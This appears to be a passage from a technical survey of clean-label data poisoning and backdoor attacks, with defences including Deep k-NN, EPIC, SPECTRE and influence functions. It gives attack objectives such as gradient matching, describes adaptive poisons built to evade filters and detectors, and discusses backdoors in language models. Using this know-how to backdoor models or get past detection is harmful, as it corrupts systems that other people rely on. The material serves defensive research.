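Feature collision mostly fails against large networks trained from scratch, because their representations change throughout training. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) measured a 1.25% success rate for the feature-collision objective on an 18-layer network. Their own attack controls the direction in which the training examples move the parameters.

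Training repeatedly changes the parameters $\theta$ by a small step against the gradient of the training loss, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}$. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ be the attacker's loss, which is low when the model gives the target the label the attacker wants. One small step changes it by approximately

$$-\alpha\, \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}$$

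If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, this quantity is negative, and ordinary training also serves the attacker. Adding the target to the data with a false label would achieve this directly. Instead, the attacker makes small changes $\Delta_i$ to correctly labelled images $x_i$ so that together they have a similar effect. The changes minimise

$$1 - \frac{g_{\text{adv}} \cdot g_{\text{poison}}}{\lVert g_{\text{adv}} \rVert\, \lVert g_{\text{poison}} \rVert}, \qquad g_{\text{poison}} = \sum_i \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i + \Delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

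where $g_{\text{adv}}$ is the gradient of the attacker's loss and $y_i$ is the correct label of $x_i$. The expression is zero when the two gradients point in exactly the same direction.

The attacker computes these gradients on one trained network, but the victim's network passes through many other parameter values during training. Geiping and colleagues proved that the attacker's loss keeps falling as long as the gradients stay aligned and the steps are small enough. Continued alignment isn't guaranteed, but the average alignment stayed positive throughout a training run that the researchers monitored.

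MetaPoison had already succeeded against networks trained from scratch, but Geiping and colleagues estimated that it would need over 500 days on a graphics processor to poison ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million photographs. Gradient matching needed less than four hours. It was less reliable against unfamiliar models. When the researchers uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to a commercial Google service that trains models for its customers, the resulting model gave the target the attacker's label in one of five runs.

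### Label-consistent backdoors

The two attacks above change the model's output for a chosen target. Turner and colleagues wanted a backdoor that would work on any image with a trigger. They first tried adding the trigger to correctly labelled images of the target class. Even with a quarter of the class poisoned, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. A network can recognise a dog by its ears and muzzle, so training does little to make it associate a small pattern with the label "dog".

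They therefore made the dog harder to recognise. Before adding the trigger, they changed each image $x$, within a fixed distance $\varepsilon$, to minimise

$$-\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x'),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

where $F_\theta$ is a separate network trained in advance and $y$ is the true label. Minimising the negative loss means making that network as wrong as possible. A person still sees a dog, but the victim's network struggles to find one and learns to rely on the trigger. The training losses support this explanation. The victim's loss on the poisons was low with the trigger present and stayed high when the researchers removed it.

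The table lists the main results. For feature collision and gradient matching, success means the share of trials in which the model gave one target the attacker's label. For the backdoors, it means the share of test images with the trigger that the model gave the attacker's label, as before.

| Attack | What the victim trained | Poisons | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Last layer, two classes | 1 | 100% |
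| Feature collision with faint overlay | All layers, from a trained network | 50 | About 60% |
| Gradient matching, CIFAR-10 | Whole network from scratch | 500 (1%) | 90% |
| Gradient matching, ImageNet | Whole network from scratch | 0.05% of images | 80% |
| Label-consistent backdoor, visible trigger | Whole network from scratch | 75 (0.15%) | Over 50% for half the classes |

With a less visible trigger, the backdoor needed at least 300 poisons. These figures also depend heavily on the set-up. On a common benchmark with tighter limits on pixel changes, gradient matching succeeded in 45% of trials on one type of network and 8% on another. An earlier version of the attack by Turner and colleagues succeeded in at most 2% of trials.

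### Why checking labels fails

Turner and colleagues also tested a simple check on mislabelled poisons. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, computed its loss on each of 50,000 training images, and inspected the images with the highest loss. The first 300 or so contained about 20 of the 100 poisons, all with obviously wrong labels.

The same check could flag some clean-label poisons, since a clean network tends to mistake a collision poison for a member of the target's class. But the human reviewer would then see a dog labelled "dog" and return it to the training set. Training loss is no better a guide, since Turner and colleagues found that their poisons had losses similar to those of clean images, and often lower.

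A clean-label poison can still be detected from its representation, because some attacks require that representation to be in an unusual place. The representation of a collision poison labelled "dog", for example, has to lie among those of fish. Backdoor poisons share a trigger, which may move their representations in the same direction, and SPECTRE removed every poison in its nine clean-label tests. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) therefore overgeneralizes when it describes clean-label poisons as defeating plain spectral filters. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) likewise describes them as evading standard anomaly detectors.

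Gradient matching constrains the gradients of all the layers together, so a poison's final representation can stay among those of its own class. Geiping and colleagues planted 2,000 poisons in a class of 5,000 images and removed the 10% that an outlier filter ranked as most unusual. This removed 248 poisons, while random removal would have removed 200 on average. The test was difficult, though, because poisons made up 40% of the class and so distorted any estimate of what was typical.

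### Deep k-NN

Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, used the collision poison's position to detect it. For each training example, their method finds the $k$ examples with the most similar representations and removes the example if its label is not the most common one among these neighbours. For instance, it removes an image labelled "dog" if most of its neighbours are labelled "fish".

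The defender has to choose $k$ without knowing the number of poisons. A set of $n$ poisons can supply at most $n$ votes for their own label, so when $k$ is greater than $2n$ and the other neighbours all belong to the target's class, that class has a majority. Peri and colleagues recommend setting $k$ to between one and two times the number of examples in a class. Larger values start to remove genuine examples.

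The method removed 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons, along with 0.6% of the clean images. It removed all 510 poisons from the attack of Zhu, Huang and colleagues, along with 4.3% of the clean images. Both attacks were small, with 50 poisons at a time in the first experiment and five in the second. The representations also came from networks trained only on clean data, an advantage the filters in the previous section lacked.

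Bullseye Polytope shows that if poisons outnumber examples of the target's true class, they outvote the genuine neighbours and mostly pass. The vote also works less well if the target belongs to none of the training classes, since no class then dominates its neighbourhood. Stopping the Bullseye Polytope attack completely required discarding more than 70 examples, 45 of them clean.

### EPIC

Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, used gradients to look for poisons. They first asked how many of 500 poisons an attack needed. The smallest set that still made the attack work contained about 8% of the poisons for gradient matching against a network trained from scratch, and about 90% in transfer learning. Small pixel changes are rarely enough to match the target's gradient across a whole network, but matching it in the last layer alone is much easier.

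According to Yang and colleagues, these effective poisons become isolated early in training. Each starts from a different photograph and moves towards the target's gradient along its own path, leaving its class without joining the other poisons. Their defence, EPIC, looks for such isolated examples. Within each class, it chooses a set $S$ of $m$ central examples that approximately minimises

$$\sum_i \min_{j \in S} \lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_i - \nabla \mathcal{L}_j \rVert_2$$

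where $\nabla \mathcal{L}_i$ is the gradient for example $i$. It then assigns every example to its nearest centre and drops the centres that attracted no other example. EPIC repeats this every few passes through the data.

Yang and colleagues tested EPIC against gradient matching, an attack that succeeded 45% of the time without a defence. The mildest version of EPIC cut the success rate to 2.3% and reduced accuracy from 95.0% to 92.5%. The strongest cut the success rate to 0.7% and reduced accuracy to 87.1%. Spectral signatures reduced the success rate to 10%, and activation clustering reduced it to 11%. If only about 40 of the 500 poisons mattered, a filter could stop the attack while missing most of the 500.

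### The 2024 comparison

*Have You Poisoned My Data?* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini, 2024) compared these defences in transfer learning with much less data. The victim trained the last stage of a classifier on 50 images from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The poisons looked like ships, and the targets were frogs. The table shows results for one type of network, and each cell gives the remaining attack success rate followed by the model's accuracy. The researchers counted only attacks that worked without a defence, so the starting success rate was 100%. A model trained on clean data was 89.5% accurate.

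| Defence | Feature collision | Bullseye Polytope | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 16.0% / 89.0% | 95.6% / 87.1% | 48.2% / 87.6% |
| Spectral signatures | 3.6% / 84.0% | 74.4% / 65.1% | 74.3% / 64.7% |
| EPIC, mildest setting | 0.0% / 72.7% | 0.0% / 73.9% | 0.0% / 73.0% |
| New method | 1.2% / 89.4% | 5.6% / 89.4% | 3.3% / 89.4% |

Poisons made up 14% of the data in these tests, or about 70 images. They therefore outnumbered the 50 frogs, and Deep k-NN tends to fail in that situation. They probably also outnumbered the clean ships, which would break an assumption of spectral signatures. In a second experiment with varying numbers of poisons, Deep k-NN generally worked when there were few, but spectral signatures still failed against the two stronger attacks.

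EPIC stopped every attack but lowered accuracy by at least 15 percentage points, and its strongest setting left accuracy below 33%. It had not lowered accuracy in its original transfer-learning tests. De Gaspari and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, because Yang and colleagues had used the full CIFAR-10 training set. With only 50 images per class, EPIC can remove few examples without hurting accuracy.

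The new method also looks for a mismatch between an example's label and its position, but it uses statistics from many layers instead of only the last. It computes an average for each class and removes an example if the nearest average belongs to another class. The reasoning is that a successful poison has to move towards the target's class somewhere in the network, even if its final representation looks normal. The method needs a trained network, so it does not cover training from scratch.

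### Results from 2026

Han and colleagues tested seven clean-label attacks, most of them with 500 poisons in CIFAR-10. Their defence, SAGE, requires two poisons and 20 clean images that an expert has already confirmed. It compares every other training image with these 22 and removes those that resemble the poisons more than the clean ones.

In one gradient-matching test, the undefended attack succeeded in 95% of trials. SAGE reduced the success rate to 5% by removing about 897 images, including 480 of the 500 poisons. EPIC also reduced it to 5%, but it removed over 20,000 images and only about 60 of the poisons, far fewer than random removal on that scale would have caught. With Deep k-NN, the rate fell to 10% after the filter removed 225 images, 39 of them poisons. These results fit the finding that a small share of the poisons causes most of the attack's effect. But something else may also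 have differed between the defended and undefended training runs and weakened the attack. With Deep k-NN, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.1%, a surprisingly large drop for a filter that removed less than 0.5% of the data.

The backdoor results show how much the choice of images to poison can matter. Narcissus uses a trigger optimised to push images strongly towards the target class. The three versions of Wicked Oddities use older triggers but select which images to poison. FLARE is a recent filter that combines representations from all layers. Each cell gives the attack success rate followed by the accuracy.

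| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | FLARE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% / 95.2% | 4.3% / 90.2% | 12.4% / 90.5% | 4.5% / 53.6% | 13.1% / 92.8% |
| Wicked, patch | 89.7% / 94.7% | 89.2% / 94.7% | 89.6% / 94.3% | 7.0% / 55.1% | 27.2% / 94.9% |
| Wicked, blended image | 93.8% / 94.7% | 93.8% / 94.5% | 56.1% / 94.3% | 10.2% / 45.9% | 46.2% / 94.7% |
| Wicked, faint pattern | 93.7% / 94.5% | 93.8% / 94.1% | 76.1% / 94.0% | 7.2% / 49.4% | 34.0% / 94.0% |

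Activation clustering nearly eliminated Narcissus but did almost nothing against Wicked Oddities. No defence in the table brought that attack's success rate below 27% without ruining the model. SAGE had the best balance between stopping the attack and preserving the model, but it needs two confirmed poisons to start, and these are hard to find when annotators miss most poisons.

### What carries over to text

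The definition applies directly to a text classifier, where each text has a separate label such as "positive review". It extends to a chatbot's training examples if the response counts as the label. A poisoned example is then clean-label if a careful reader would accept the response as a good answer to the prompt.

Pretraining on raw text differs because the labels are the next tokens, which the attacker also writes. The closest equivalent to a clean-label poison is a document whose content a careful reader would accept.

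Gradient matching could in principle carry over to text, because its objective needs a loss and not a set of classes. The changes would be harder to hide, since an attacker can alter a pixel by an invisible amount, but even the smallest edit to a text replaces a character or word that a reader can see. Label-consistent backdoors may need less adaptation, although the image experiments do not test this. Ordinary text is full of names and numbers that the context does not predict, so training already pushes a model to use any cue that helps predict them.

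Deep k-NN compares an example's label with those of its neighbours, and EPIC looks for isolated examples within a class, so neither applies directly to a corpus without labels or classes. A defender could search for isolated gradients across the whole corpus, but documents on rare subjects might well stand out too.

*HalluProbe* (2026) discusses an intermediate case, models that generate text about images, where a clean-label attack ties a trigger to a particular output token without changing any labels. The study describes such backdoors as generally weaker than those made with mislabelled examples but harder to notice. It suggests looking for odd behaviour when the model is in use instead of relying on finding the poisons in its training data.

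## Attacks designed against a known filter

Many of the attacks in the last two sections are older than the filters tested on them. But a real attacker may read the paper that describes a filter and design poisons to get past it. Researchers call this an adaptive attack.

A published detection rate is usually an average over a list of known attacks. An attacker isn't bound by that list and needs only one attack that works. Let $S(a)$ be the success rate of attack $a$ after the defender has filtered the data and retrained the model. Against an informed attacker, the figure that matters is

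$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} S(a)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ contains every attack within the attacker's means. Nobody can compute this maximum, because nobody can list every attack. Each adaptive attack that researchers try only shows that it is at least so high.

A filter that works well against known attacks can fail against one designed to evade it. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested a filter for images paired with text on 19 known attacks. It removed 98.4% of the poisons on average and never less than 90%. They then reworked the images and wording of one attack with full knowledge of the filter, and the share of poisons removed fell from 100% to 1%. The reworked attack was also much weaker, so the attacker gained less than the drop in detection suggests.

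### Poisons that meet the filter's own test

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, made the filter part of the attacker's calculation. They attacked linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of an input by a weight and add up the results. The goal was to raise the error rate on ordinary test data. The attacker could add poisons amounting to 3% of the clean data, and the defender discarded the 5% of each class with the highest outlier scores. In simplified form, the attacker solves

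$$\max_{D_p} \; L(\hat\theta; D_{\text{test}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |D_p| = \varepsilon |D_c| \;\text{ and }\; s(x) \le \tau \text{ for every } x \in D_p$$

where $D_c$ is the clean data, $D_p$ the set of poisons, $\varepsilon$ is 0.03, and $L$ is the test loss of the parameters $\hat\theta$ that the defender learns from both sets. The last condition requires every poison to pass the filter.

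The researchers tried five filters, one at a time. Each used a different outlier score:

- the distance from the class mean
- the distance from the class mean along the line that joins the two class means
- the loss under a model trained on the unfiltered data
- the distance from the few directions that account for most of the data's variation
- the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour

The nearest-neighbour filter is the easiest to defeat. If an attacker puts six poisons in almost the same place, each has five very close neighbours, so its score is near zero however far the group is from the rest of the data. Clumping also helps against two of the other filters. A model reduces its training loss more by fitting a group than one isolated point, so clumped poisons tend to have a low loss. A clump can also pull the main directions of variation towards itself.

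Clumping poisons together need not weaken the attack. Koh and colleagues proved that, for two common kinds of linear classifier, an attacker can replace any scattered set of poisons with the same number or fewer at just two locations and still produce the same trained model. The proof assumes that the region the filter permits is fixed and convex, meaning that a straight line between any two permitted points stays inside it. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but an attacker can add a little random noise to make the copies differ.

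The two filters based on class means are harder to manipulate, because a 3% share of poisons can barely move a mean. Against these filters, the attacker has to search the permitted region for the most damaging position. The table shows the error rates the attacks reached against whichever filter limited the damage most.

| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Error, clean data | Error, 3% poison |
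|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | Barely changed |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Enron spam emails | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 24% |
| IMDB film reviews | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29% |

None of the older attacks tested could get past the filters. One of them, even with some of the new improvements, raised the spam error only to 10%, because the loss filter caught its poisons. A defender who had tested only that attack would have greatly underestimated the danger.

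The attack had little effect on the digits, and earlier theoretical work had already shown that the two mean-based filters protect that dataset when poisons are few, possibly because it has few features relative to its number of examples. Suppose that $d$ features vary independently, each with standard deviation $\sigma$. A typical clean example then lies about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from its class mean, so a distance filter has to allow at least that distance. An attacker can place a poison that far from the mean in a single direction, where clean examples rarely lie beyond $3\sigma$. With 5,116 features, the distance is about $72\sigma$. Real features are neither independent nor equally variable, and four datasets are too few to test this explanation. But it fits the result of removing the second filter, which limits movement in one important direction. Without that filter, 1% of poison raised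 the error on the digits to 4%.

These attackers knew the clean data, the test data and the training method. When the defender changed that method by stopping training early or using a different loss function, the attacks still got past four of the filters. The loss filter became much more effective, because its scores depend on the trained model, which the attacker had predicted wrongly. Keeping the training method secret may therefore help a filter of this kind.

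### Poisons that mix with clean examples

Anyone with a trusted test set would notice an increase in error from 3% to 24%. Backdoors are harder to notice, but activation clustering and spectral signatures are designed to detect clumps of poisoned examples. An attacker who wants to get a backdoor past these filters therefore has to keep the poisons from clumping.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, investigated whether an attack can keep poisons from separating from clean examples in a model's representations. They first confirmed that the poisons do separate in six existing attacks of different kinds. One cause is the strong signal that a trigger needs to override the rest of the picture. They suggested that the model may also learn a separate rule based only on the trigger. Their own attacks keep the trigger from dominating,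 so the model has to combine it with the picture's ordinary content. The poisons also differ from one another, which spreads out their representations.

The researchers tested both attacks on CIFAR-10, using 150 poisons with the attacker's label (0.3% of the data) and some other altered images to support them. Each table cell gives the share of the 150 poisons that the filter removed, and then the attack success rate after retraining. The SCAn filter tests whether a class contains one group of representations or two.

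| Filter | Patch | Adaptive patch | Blended image | Adaptive blended image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 99.9% | – / 97.5% | – / 89.0% | – / 76.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 98.0% / 1.3% | 10.0% / 93.1% | 53.8% / 58.6% | 13.3% / 62.0% |
| Activation clustering | 100.0% / 1.1% | 0.0% / 97.5% | 0.0% / 87.8% | 0.0% / 76.0% |
| SCAn | 99.1% / 1.0% | 0.0% / 97.5% | 0.0% / 87.8% | 0.0% / 78.2% |
| SPECTRE | 100.0% / 0.8% | 0.0% / 94.8% | 96.4% / 5.7% | 6.9% / 69.0% |

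The contrast is clearest for SPECTRE, which removed at least 96% of the poisons in each of the six older attacks but at most 7% in the adaptive ones. Activation clustering and SCAn had already missed every poison in the ordinary blended attack, so the adaptive version could not do better against them. Spectral signatures still did better than chance against the adaptive attacks, because it removed a larger share of the poisons than of the clean images, of which it discarded about 4.5%.

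The attackers did not have to know which of the four filters the defender would use, because all four depend on latent separability and the same poisons got past all of them. *TED-LaST* (2025), which proposes a defence built to withstand adaptive attacks, describes the same weakness in SCAn and similar weaknesses in two detectors that examine inputs while the model is in use.

When the researchers used their knowledge of which examples were poisoned to fit the best straight boundary between poisons and clean examples, the two groups still differed somewhat. Attackers who control the whole training process have removed this difference, but Qi and colleagues left open whether an attacker can do so through the data alone. A defender who doesn't know which examples are poisoned can't fit that boundary, though a better filter might still find part of the difference.

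### What hiding costs the attacker

A poison has to change the model, and the most damaging changes are often the easiest to see. Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured this trade-off for LASSO, a method that fits a linear model while setting the weights of less useful features to zero. They began with an existing attack that moves a poison in the most harmful direction. On data on spam, credit applications and US Congress votes, three of four standard outlier detectors always gave the poisons the highest scores.

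The researchers then subtracted a penalty from the attacker's objective:

$$W'(x) = W(x) - \phi\, \Lambda(x)$$

Here $W(x)$ is the damage done by a poison $x$, $\Lambda(x)$ is how easily a detector could find it, and $\phi$ sets how much the attacker cares about detection. In the tested version, the penalty is zero within a chosen distance of the nearest genuine example and infinite beyond it. Most of the resulting poisons no longer had the highest outlier scores. But across the three datasets, poisons that did more damage also had higher scores.

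On a small artificial dataset, one poison among 50 genuine examples reduced accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%. When the poison had to pass a distance filter, accuracy fell only to about 94%. The filter therefore prevented roughly three-quarters of the accuracy loss, even though it did not catch the poison. But a strict filter also rejects genuine new data when conditions change.

This example had only two features, which gives an attacker few ways to disguise poisons. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, the distance filter was also essential, since an attacker who could place poisons anywhere could do unlimited damage. Even with the filter, the spam classifier's error rose by 21 percentage points. Attackers may have to weaken their poisons to avoid detection, but the weakened poisons can still do substantial damage.

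Qi and colleagues measured the trade-off for the adaptive blended attack by varying how strongly they restrained the trigger's signal while keeping the number of poisons with the attacker's label at 150.

| Restraint | Success, no filter | Poisons removed by SPECTRE | Success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| Weak | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| Moderate | 74.1% | 0.0% | 78.2% |
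| Strong | 56.5% | 0.0% | 62.8% |

An attacker who expects SPECTRE would choose the moderate setting, which lowers the success rate by about 15 percentage points without a filter but raises it by almost 70 with one. (Success rates are sometimes higher after filtering than without it, probably because training runs vary.) Staying hidden also limits the number of poisons, since the filters began to find them when there were about 1,000, but 150 are enough for the attack to work. Using fewer poisons is not enough to hide an attack, however. When the ordinary blended attack used only 50, SPECTRE still removed 84% of them.

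### Hiding from a detector and surviving repair

A defender can also examine the finished model. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) considers a defender who has a small set of trusted images. The defender can use them to test whether the model has a backdoor, or to repair the model by training it further on them while pushing its representations away from the old ones. Lukas and Kerschbaum allowed the repair to reduce accuracy by at most 2 percentage points.

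They argue that an attacker has to both evade detection and survive repair. With more poisons, a backdoor is more likely to survive repair but easier to detect. Detectability is the probability that the detector gives a poisoned model a higher score than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, with a small patch as the trigger, five poisons gave a success rate of 69% and a detectability of 0.56, while twenty gave 99% and 0.80.

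The next table includes the two adaptive attacks of Qi and colleagues. The last two columns show the attack success rate after repair with a set of trusted images 1% or 2.5% the size of the training set.

| Dataset and attack | Poisons | Success | Detectability | Repair, 1% | Repair, 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 50 | 100% | 0.76 | 3% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10, adaptive blended image | 50 | 94% | 0.65 | 0% | 0% |
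| CIFAR-10, adaptive patch | 50 | 100% | 0.73 | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet, patch | 4,000 | 97% | 0.97 | 20% | 4% |
| ImageNet, adaptive blended image | 4,000 | 56% | 0.95 | 44% | 5% |
| ImageNet, adaptive patch | 4,000 | 75% | 1.00 | 48% | 3% |

The poisons that mixed with clean examples in the earlier tests did not protect the attacker here. On ImageNet, the detector nearly always identified the poisoned model. On CIFAR-10 it was unreliable, and most of the protection came from repair. A defender who repaired only suspicious-looking models would have missed many poisoned ones, so repair has to be routine.

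Lukas and Kerschbaum also designed a poisoning attack against their own defences. It still succeeded at least 35% of the time after repair, even with trusted images amounting to 5% of the training set, but it was easy to detect. They found no poisoning attack that was both hard to detect and hard to repair. But an attacker who controlled the training process kept a success rate of at least 75% after repair, with a detectability of no more than 0.66.

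This evidence is encouraging for defenders who have trusted data, but 2.5% of ImageNet is about 30,000 labelled images. Repair also worked less well on CLIP, a larger model that links images with text. With 1% trusted data, the defence could reliably detect that CLIP had a backdoor but usually couldn't remove it within the accuracy limit. The study mainly varied the number of poisons, so a different kind of adaptive attack might escape the trade-off. The findings also don't directly help a data filter, because detecting a backdoor does not identify the examples that caused it.

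### Whether the cost protects anyone

Having to evade a filter protects the defender only if it leaves the attacker able to do little harm. Evasion limited the harm on the handwritten digits, but not on the spam emails or with the backdoors of Qi and colleagues. Tests from 2025 and 2026 are similarly mixed, and several are weaker evidence than they appear.

Researchers who propose a defence usually design the adaptive attacks against it themselves, and they may not try everything an attacker would. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) filters data for fine-tuning language models by measuring how evenly each example's gradient is spread over different directions. The paper's adaptive attack diluted the poisons with ordinary text. The filter still found every poison in all eight tests, and the attack success rate fell to zero. But the attack kept the same trigger and the same malicious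 output, and it poisoned 10% of the data. Changing the output or using far fewer poisons would make the test harder.

*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) reports that many poisons from one adaptive attack escaped its filter, but that most of these had weak triggers. The attacks of Qi and colleagues also relied on weakly triggered poisons and still produced working backdoors, so the strength of a single poison does not reliably predict the combined effect of many.

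Detectors that watch a model in use appear to be harder to evade. *SpecGuard* (2026) builds on a common way of speeding up language models, in which a small model proposes text and the large model accepts or rejects it. A trigger makes the large model reject more proposals. When the attacker mildly suppressed this signal during training, the backdoor kept working, but detectability was still 0.92. Strong suppression hid the signal but eliminated most of the attack's success. This kind of detector monitors the misbehaviour, which the attacker can't remove without giving up the attack. A data filter examines only the training data, where the poisons need not resemble the behaviour they cause.

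Li and colleagues tried to give a data filter the same advantage. They reasoned that an attacker can disguise an anomaly, but the attack still depends on the poisons' joint influence on training. Their filter therefore looks for traces of that influence, such as a phrase that recurs across otherwise unrelated images. This worked well against one attack, BadCLIP++. Modifying the attack to reduce detection to 1% also lowered its success rate from 87.4% to 8.1%, even with no filter in place.

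Varying the wording in another attack, Text-Guided Backdoor, reduced the share of poisons the filter removed to 12.7% and raised the success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%, about half of the 31% that the original attack achieved with no filter. The filter also missed the original BadCLIP++ poisons, without any change in wording, at all four of the poisoning rates below 5% that the researchers tried.

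## Tracing poisons by their effect on the model

Li and colleagues reasoned that an attacker can disguise poisons but still needs them to affect the model. If so, a defender could look for the examples that cause the effect instead of examples that look strange. The defender would measure each example's influence, which is how much removing it or giving it more weight would change the model's behaviour.

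But poisons need to have a large effect only as a set. If 250 poisons together produce a backdoor, each may contribute a 250th of it, and removing one may make no difference. In tests by Yang and colleagues, for example, gradient matching against a network trained from scratch needed only about 8% of its poisons.

### Deriving the influence of one example

The direct way to measure an example's influence is to remove it and retrain the model, but this is far too slow to repeat for every example. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted a shortcut from statistics that calculates what would happen if one example counted very slightly more.

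Let $z$ be a training example with its label and $\mathcal{L}(z, \theta)$ the loss on it when the model has parameters $\theta$. Training on $n$ examples looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}(z_i, \theta)$$

Now give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\gamma$, so that training minimises $R(\theta) + \gamma \mathcal{L}(z, \theta)$ and arrives at slightly different parameters $\hat\theta_\gamma$. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

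$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\gamma) + \gamma \nabla \mathcal{L}(z, \hat\theta_\gamma) = 0$$

Write $\Delta = \hat\theta_\gamma - \hat\theta$ for the change in the parameters. When $\Delta$ is small, $\nabla R(\hat\theta_\gamma)$ is approximately $\nabla R(\hat\theta) + H\Delta$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$ at $\hat\theta$, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. The term $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero because $\hat\theta$ was a minimum to begin with. Ignoring terms smaller than $\gamma$ leaves

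$$\Delta \approx -\gamma H^{-1} \nabla \mathcal{L}(z, \hat\theta)$$

Each example has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so removing $z$ corresponds to $\gamma = -1/n$. The loss on some test input $z'$ then changes by approximately

$$I(z, z') = \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(z', \hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(z, \hat\theta)$$

A positive value means that removing $z$ would make the model less likely to give the answer in $z'$. If $z'$ is an input with the trigger, paired with the attacker's label, the poisons should have positive values. Because of the factor $H^{-1}$, an example has more influence if it pulls the parameters in a direction that the other examples barely constrain.

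### A model with one parameter

Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$, its estimate of some quantity, and the loss on a measurement $x$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(x - \theta)^2$, so the best estimate is the average of the measurements. The data contain 95 genuine measurements of 0 and five poisoned measurements of 20, so $\hat\theta = 1$.

The gradient for a measurement is $\hat\theta - x$, which is $-19$ for a poison and $1$ for a genuine measurement. The second derivative is 1, so $H = 1$. According to the formula, removing one poison changes the estimate by $\tfrac{1}{100} \times (-19) = -0.19$. The actual change is $80/99 - 1$, or about $-0.192$.

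If the attacker only needs the estimate to stay above 0.5, the attack still works after removing any two poisons, which leaves an estimate of 0.61. Removing a third lowers it to 0.41. Adding up the influences of individual poisons is also unreliable. For a test measurement of 0, the loss is 0.5, and the formula predicts that removing one poison lowers it by 0.19. For five poisons, these predictions add up to 0.95, almost twice the total loss.

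The poisons in this example are easy to pick out. Suppose instead that the genuine data are 450 measurements of $-10$ and 450 of $10$, and the attacker adds 100 more measurements of $10$. The estimate again moves from 0 to 1, but each poison now has exactly the same influence as each genuine measurement of $10$, so no ranking by individual influence can separate them.

### Where the formula is only approximate

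The derivation assumes that training reached the minimum of a smooth, bowl-shaped loss. Neural networks have more complicated losses, and developers usually stop training before reaching a minimum. Koh and Liang tested the formula on a small network with 2,616 parameters that had not converged. For the 100 training examples predicted to most influence the loss on a test image, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. They left open how to handle larger changes, such as removing a whole subpopulation.

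They also used influence to design an attack. They trained only the last layer of a network, on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. An invisible change to one training photograph flipped the model's answer on 57% of the 591 test photographs they tried, and changing ten training photographs flipped it on all but one. A single example can therefore determine the model's answer when there is little data and only the last layer is trained. Influence also has the best chance of finding poisons one at a time under these conditions.

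### TracIn

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced TracIn, which avoids the Hessian by following the training process. It uses the same approximation as gradient matching, that a training step of size $\eta$ on example $z$ lowers the loss on $z'$ by about $\eta\, \nabla\mathcal{L}(z, \theta) \cdot \nabla\mathcal{L}(z', \theta)$. The defender searches for examples that make this product large, which is what the attacker designs poisons to do.

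Adding up this product over every step would mean replaying the whole of training. TracIn instead uses $k$ checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters that developers save along the way:

$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla\mathcal{L}(z, \theta_i) \cdot \nabla\mathcal{L}(z', \theta_i)$$

Here $\theta_i$ and $\eta_i$ are the parameters and step size at the $i$-th checkpoint. This definition suits poisons better than measuring the effect of removing an example. If an attacker plants two identical poisons, removing one may change nothing, but TracIn assigns influence to both.

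The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that the underlying theory unrealistically assumes training on one example at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that relying on a few checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. Garima and colleagues found that estimates from a checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step calculation than estimates from the last checkpoint, because gradients shrink as the model fits the data.

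### Influence in large language models

The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has a billion billion entries, too many to compute directly. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC on four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC treats the layers separately and builds each layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices, which take little compute to invert. The patterns of influence varied significantly with model size, so results from a small model may not carry over to a large one.

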